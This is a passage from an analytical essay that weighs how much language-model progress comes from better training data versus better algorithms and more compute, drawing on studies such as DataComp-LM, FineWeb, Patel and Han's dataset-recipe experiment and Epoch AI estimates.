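Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied a similar method to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They scored each model by its loss on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. Their formula has the same two terms as the Chinchilla one, for a model with N parameters and D training tokens, but both terms shrink a little every year:

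loss = (A / N^α) × e^(−a × t) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the rates of improvement. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. At that rate, it fell 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, while the compute developers used grew about a million-fold.

They count the saving as algorithmic progress, but acknowledge that their formula cannot separate the gains from better text from the gains from better networks, and leave that to future research.

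They found a second, less obvious contribution from data. They used the Shapley method to split the improvement between pairs of models into four parts.

| Comparison | More parameters | More data | Better use of parameters | Better data, or better use of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 48.6% | 32.4% | 2.1% | 16.8% |
| LSTM (2016) to GPT-3 | 64.1% | 25.2% | 1.4% | 9.3% |
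| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 | 48.7% | 46.3% | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 56.8% | 35.9% | 0.8% | 6.4% |

Ho and colleagues add the first two columns and conclude that 60% to 95% of progress came from "compute scaling". For the step from the 2012 network to GPT-3, the sum is 81%, including 32 percentage points from more text. If part of the last column is also due to better text, data's share is between 32% and 49%. With nearly the same method, data's share was 10% on ImageNet, where the standard training set did not change.

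The last column is the least reliable. In a 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Anson Ho wrote that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the efficiency gain from data to parameters, though the total was more stable.

Loss is also a poor measure of a training set's quality, which has to be measured by testing what a model can do. Suppose a developer replaces half of the forum posts in a model's training data with textbooks. The model will probably answer exam questions better and predict forum posts worse, so if the test measures loss on forum posts, the model will appear to have gotten worse. Gundlach and colleagues compared networks by their loss on a fixed collection of text and did not vary the dataset, so they could not have detected a gain from better data. They point out that a loss score is only meaningful relative to the text used.

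### Two arguments for data

Beren Millidge's main example in 2025 compared Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, with Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025. He describes their architectures and training methods as practically identical, yet Qwen3 is far better. In his view, a developer with unlimited amounts of the kind of text used to train Llama 2 would need vastly more compute to match Qwen3.

Millidge attributes most of the difference to Qwen3's training set, which is larger and much more similar to the tasks used to test models. It includes a great deal of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, whereas Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. He suspects that Llama 2 knows more about subjects nobody tests, such as obscure forum posts from 2008 and the history of internet spam. If he is right, part of the apparent gain in model efficiency comes from training on data that resembles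 the tests.

The comparison is suggestive, but it changes several things at once. A larger training set takes more compute to process, so most studies would attribute some of Qwen3's advantage to compute. Millidge also accepts that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers was a real algorithmic advance, although it depends on suitable problems.

Jack Morris made a historical argument for data the same year, in an essay reprinted as Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI*. He lists four breakthroughs and matches each with a source of data that researchers were using at scale for the first time:

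- AlexNet learned from ImageNet.
- Transformers learned from the text of the web.
- Chatbots learned from people's judgements of their answers.
- Reasoning models learned from verifiers, such as programs that run code and check the result.

According to Morris, the methods were much older. The kind of reinforcement learning used for chatbots goes back to 1992, and the loss function for next-word prediction goes back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s. He thinks that if nobody had invented the transformer, another architecture would have worked in its place. As evidence, he cites researchers who spent about a year adjusting a different kind of network until it performed about as well as a transformer trained on the same data. He infers that there is an upper limit to what any model can learn from a given dataset.

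Two networks reaching the same score is weak evidence that their training data limits performance. On ImageNet, later networks made far fewer errors than AlexNet after training on the same photographs, so models can learn far more from a training set than the first successful one did. Morris's list, like Wissner-Gross's 2016 list, also consists of successes picked afterwards.

The sources of data also sometimes existed before the progress credited to them. ImageNet was three years old when AlexNet won, and programs that check code are older than deep learning, but learning from them required a model good enough to write code that sometimes passed. Morris expects YouTube videos to be a future source, once models are efficient enough or computers powerful enough to learn from them. If he is right, the bottleneck is model efficiency or computing power, since the videos already exist.

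### How much filtering can gain

Neither argument comes with a measurement, but experiments on filtering do. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) sets up a competition to build the best training set. Participants choose text from a pool of 240 trillion Common Crawl tokens, then train a model of a given size with the same recipe and the same compute, so only the choice of text can change the result.

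Their own entry selects text in four steps:

1. A program extracts the text from each page's code. Replacing Common Crawl's ready-made text with a better extraction raised the average score on 22 tests by at least 2.5 points.
2. Simple rules remove spam and other junk.
3. Another program removes duplicates and near-duplicates.
4. A small classifier scores the remaining pages, and only the best ones go into the training set.

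The classifier uses words and pairs of neighbouring words. According to *SmolLM2* (2025), its examples of good text were instructions with answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Li and colleagues found that the classifier worked better than more elaborate methods, including asking a language model whether each page was useful. Human judgements of quality were of limited value.

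Depending on the filter used in this last step, models with 7 billion parameters scored between 35% and 44% on MMLU, a test with exam questions in 57 subjects. The finished dataset has 3.8 trillion tokens, less than 2% of the pool. A model trained on 280 billion of these tokens beat the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 by 5 points with a seventh of the compute. Another model, trained for longer, scored 64%, close to the 66% of a Llama 3 model trained with 6.6 times as much compute.

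*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a filter for educational value. A large Llama model rated sample pages, a smaller classifier learned to predict those ratings, and filtering with the classifier reduced FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. MMLU scores rose from 33% to 37%, and scores on ARC, a set of school science questions, rose from 46% to 57%. Running the classifier took 6,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Li and colleagues' figures put training a single 7-billion-parameter model on 276 billion tokens at 7,300 hours, so the filter used less computing time than one modest training run, and anyone can reuse the result.

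These gains depend on the test. In the experiments for SmolLM2, a small open model, the educational dataset gave better scores on exam-style questions, while Li and colleagues' dataset did better on two tests of common sense. The developers mixed the two.

### Crossing model recipes with datasets

In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published an experiment much like the one Millidge had proposed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public dataset and a public model recipe, which covers the architecture and training method. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The datasets range from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens and imitates GPT-2's training text, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered set of web text.

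They trained each of the 49 combinations once, using 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. To see how performance changes with compute, they also trained models at five budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP, with at least three runs for every point. At each budget, they tried several ways of dividing the compute between parameters and tokens and kept the one with the lowest loss on unseen text from the same dataset.

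Because the models were trained on different datasets, Patel and Han compared them by their average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. They then calculated compute multipliers. If a model trained on the 2019 dataset needs 10^19 FLOP to reach a certain score, and one trained on the 2025 dataset needs 8.3 × 10^17, the newer dataset has a multiplier of 12.

At 10^19 FLOP, replacing the 2019 dataset with the 2025 one gave a multiplier of 12.0. Replacing the recipe gave 3.7. Since multipliers multiply, the natural way to compare them is by their logarithms:

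data's share = ln(12.0) ÷ (ln(12.0) + ln(3.7)) = 2.48 ÷ 3.79 = 66%

Patel and Han report a joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to about 15-fold over six years (11 to 20 with their error range). If the two gains were independent, changing both would save a factor of 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. The gains therefore overlap, and the size of each again depends on which change is made first.

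| Order | Multiplier from data | Multiplier from the recipe | Data's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data first | 12.0 | 1.25 | 92% |
| New recipe first | 4.0 | 3.7 | 52% |
| Shapley average of the logarithms | 7.0 | 2.1 | 72% |

Data accounts for the larger gain in either order, but only slightly if the recipe comes first. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because the sum of one effect for the recipe and one for the dataset explains 88% of the variation in scores among the 49 combinations. That result concerns scores at a single budget, and it does not remove the gap between 44 and 15.

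Models trained on The Pile scored worse than models trained on OpenWebText, although The Pile is newer and much larger. The Pile contains many research papers, patents, legal opinions and programs. These probably help little with simple questions in everyday English, but they might have reversed the ranking on a test of patent law.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, offers a rough cross-check. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a program for training small chatbots, now reaches the same average score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. The post divides this reduction into guessed factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for better use of the chips and 8 for better data. Without the hardware factor, data accounts for 45% of the reduction on a logarithmic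 scale. The factor of 8 is a guess by someone who claims no expertise in training language models, so it adds only a plausible order of magnitude to the experiment's evidence.

### Whether the result holds for larger models

Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, about an eighth of the compute of OpenAI's first GPT and about 1/30,000 of GPT-3's. By the Chinchilla rule, that is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText has more text than that. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of better text but provides almost no evidence about the benefit of more text.

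Small models may also gain more from careful data selection. Latent Space's *information theory for language models* lists an estimate that GPT-style models memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 290 million parameters can store about 130 megabytes, and anything it memorises from junk pages leaves less room for everything else. The largest Llama 3.1 model could store about 180 gigabytes, so memorising some junk would matter less.

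Developers of large models can't filter as strictly because they need more tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on more than 32 trillion. Reaching that total would take more than eight passes through Li and colleagues' 3.8 trillion tokens, or about 25 through the educational selection. Repeating the data that many times would lose much of the benefit of filtering it. Patel and Han make the same argument and think a bigger dataset of lower average quality may be better for the largest models.

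Li and colleagues found that datasets rank in much the same order at different model sizes. Results for models with about 400 million parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with results for 7-billion-parameter models, and the correlation rose to 0.98 for models with 3 billion. The 2025 dataset is therefore probably still better than the 2019 one for a large model, but these correlations don't show that it is still worth a factor of 12.

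The experiment leaves out several other kinds of progress:

- Most of the datasets are selections from the same web archive. Patel and Han did not test synthetic text, expert-written examples or new sources, all of which could increase data's share.
- There was no reinforcement learning, which they believe is responsible for much of the progress of the past two years.
- All the models used the same tokens and the same context length, and Patel and Han tuned mainly the learning rate. They expect the true uncertainty about the recipes to be larger than their error bars.

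The gains from filtering are also finite, because once developers have found the best 2% of an archive, they can't get the same improvement from that archive again.

Patel and Han's main caution is that a compute multiplier is the wrong measure of what model research achieved. Much of that research aimed to make large training runs possible. As models grow, training can become unstable, chips can run out of memory, and communication between chips can become too slow. Techniques that solve these problems do little for a model with 290 million parameters, which would have trained without them. In most studies, their benefit appears as growth in compute.

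At the 4.2-fold yearly increase that CeSIA cites for leading models, training compute rose about 5,500-fold over six years. If better data and better recipes together added a 15-fold improvement, they account for about a quarter of the combined gain from compute, data and recipes on a logarithmic scale. Better data alone accounts for about 17%. These shares are only an illustration, since they apply multipliers from tiny models to the largest ones. They also count only the gain from better text and leave out any gain from more text.

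### Estimates from released models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released from October 2022 to March 2025, excluding reasoning models. They predicted each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from its training compute, release period and developer.

The best score in Mertens and colleagues' sample rose from 30.2% for the largest Llama 2 model to 84.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, while compute grew about 5,000-fold. They measure the improvement in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a correct answer to the chance of a wrong one.

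| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Differences between the two developers | +0.3 |
| Differences specific to the two models | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

The improvement was smaller than the formula predicts from compute alone, because GPT-4.5 did worse than expected for an OpenAI model of its size. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate, but the pattern was similar when they excluded outside estimates.

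This table does not list data separately. The number of training tokens is part of compute. Filtering methods that everyone adopted count as shared progress, which accounted for a factor of 7.5 over the period, and private datasets count as differences between developers. The 80% to 90% figure therefore does not show how much data contributed.

Differences between developers hint at data's contribution. By this measure, Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, one of the largest advantages among the major companies. Better data is a likely reason, since Microsoft trained its Phi models on textbooks that other models wrote for that purpose. However, the estimate leaves out the compute behind those other models.

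Efficiency gains were largest among small models. The compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in about two years. This fits Patel and Han's suspicion that small models benefit most from careful data selection, though distillation from larger models could produce the same pattern.

Ho's 2026 review for Epoch AI compares the main estimates of software progress, meaning savings in compute from better algorithms or better data. Their error ranges run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess is 10-fold a year, including progress in training after the text-prediction stage, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He also reports Parker Whitfill's criticism that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than Ho's 2024 study estimated.

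Ho now thinks that most software progress may come from better data, and that "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer. This is partly because architectures have changed so little. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so if efficiency rose 10-fold a year, the later model would be about a million times as efficient, which a few changes in network design can hardly explain. But Ho is not sure that better data can explain it either, since some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic text and still found very fast progress. He also suggests that a few older inventions, above all the transformer, save more compute in larger models, so that scaling up alone looks like progress from new ideas.

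The assumed rate of software progress changes how credit is divided between compute and software more than any refinement of the method does. If training compute grows 4.2-fold a year and software improves 10-fold, compute accounts for 38% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. Compute's share is 67% if software improves 2-fold, Ho's lower figure, and 27% if it improves 50-fold.
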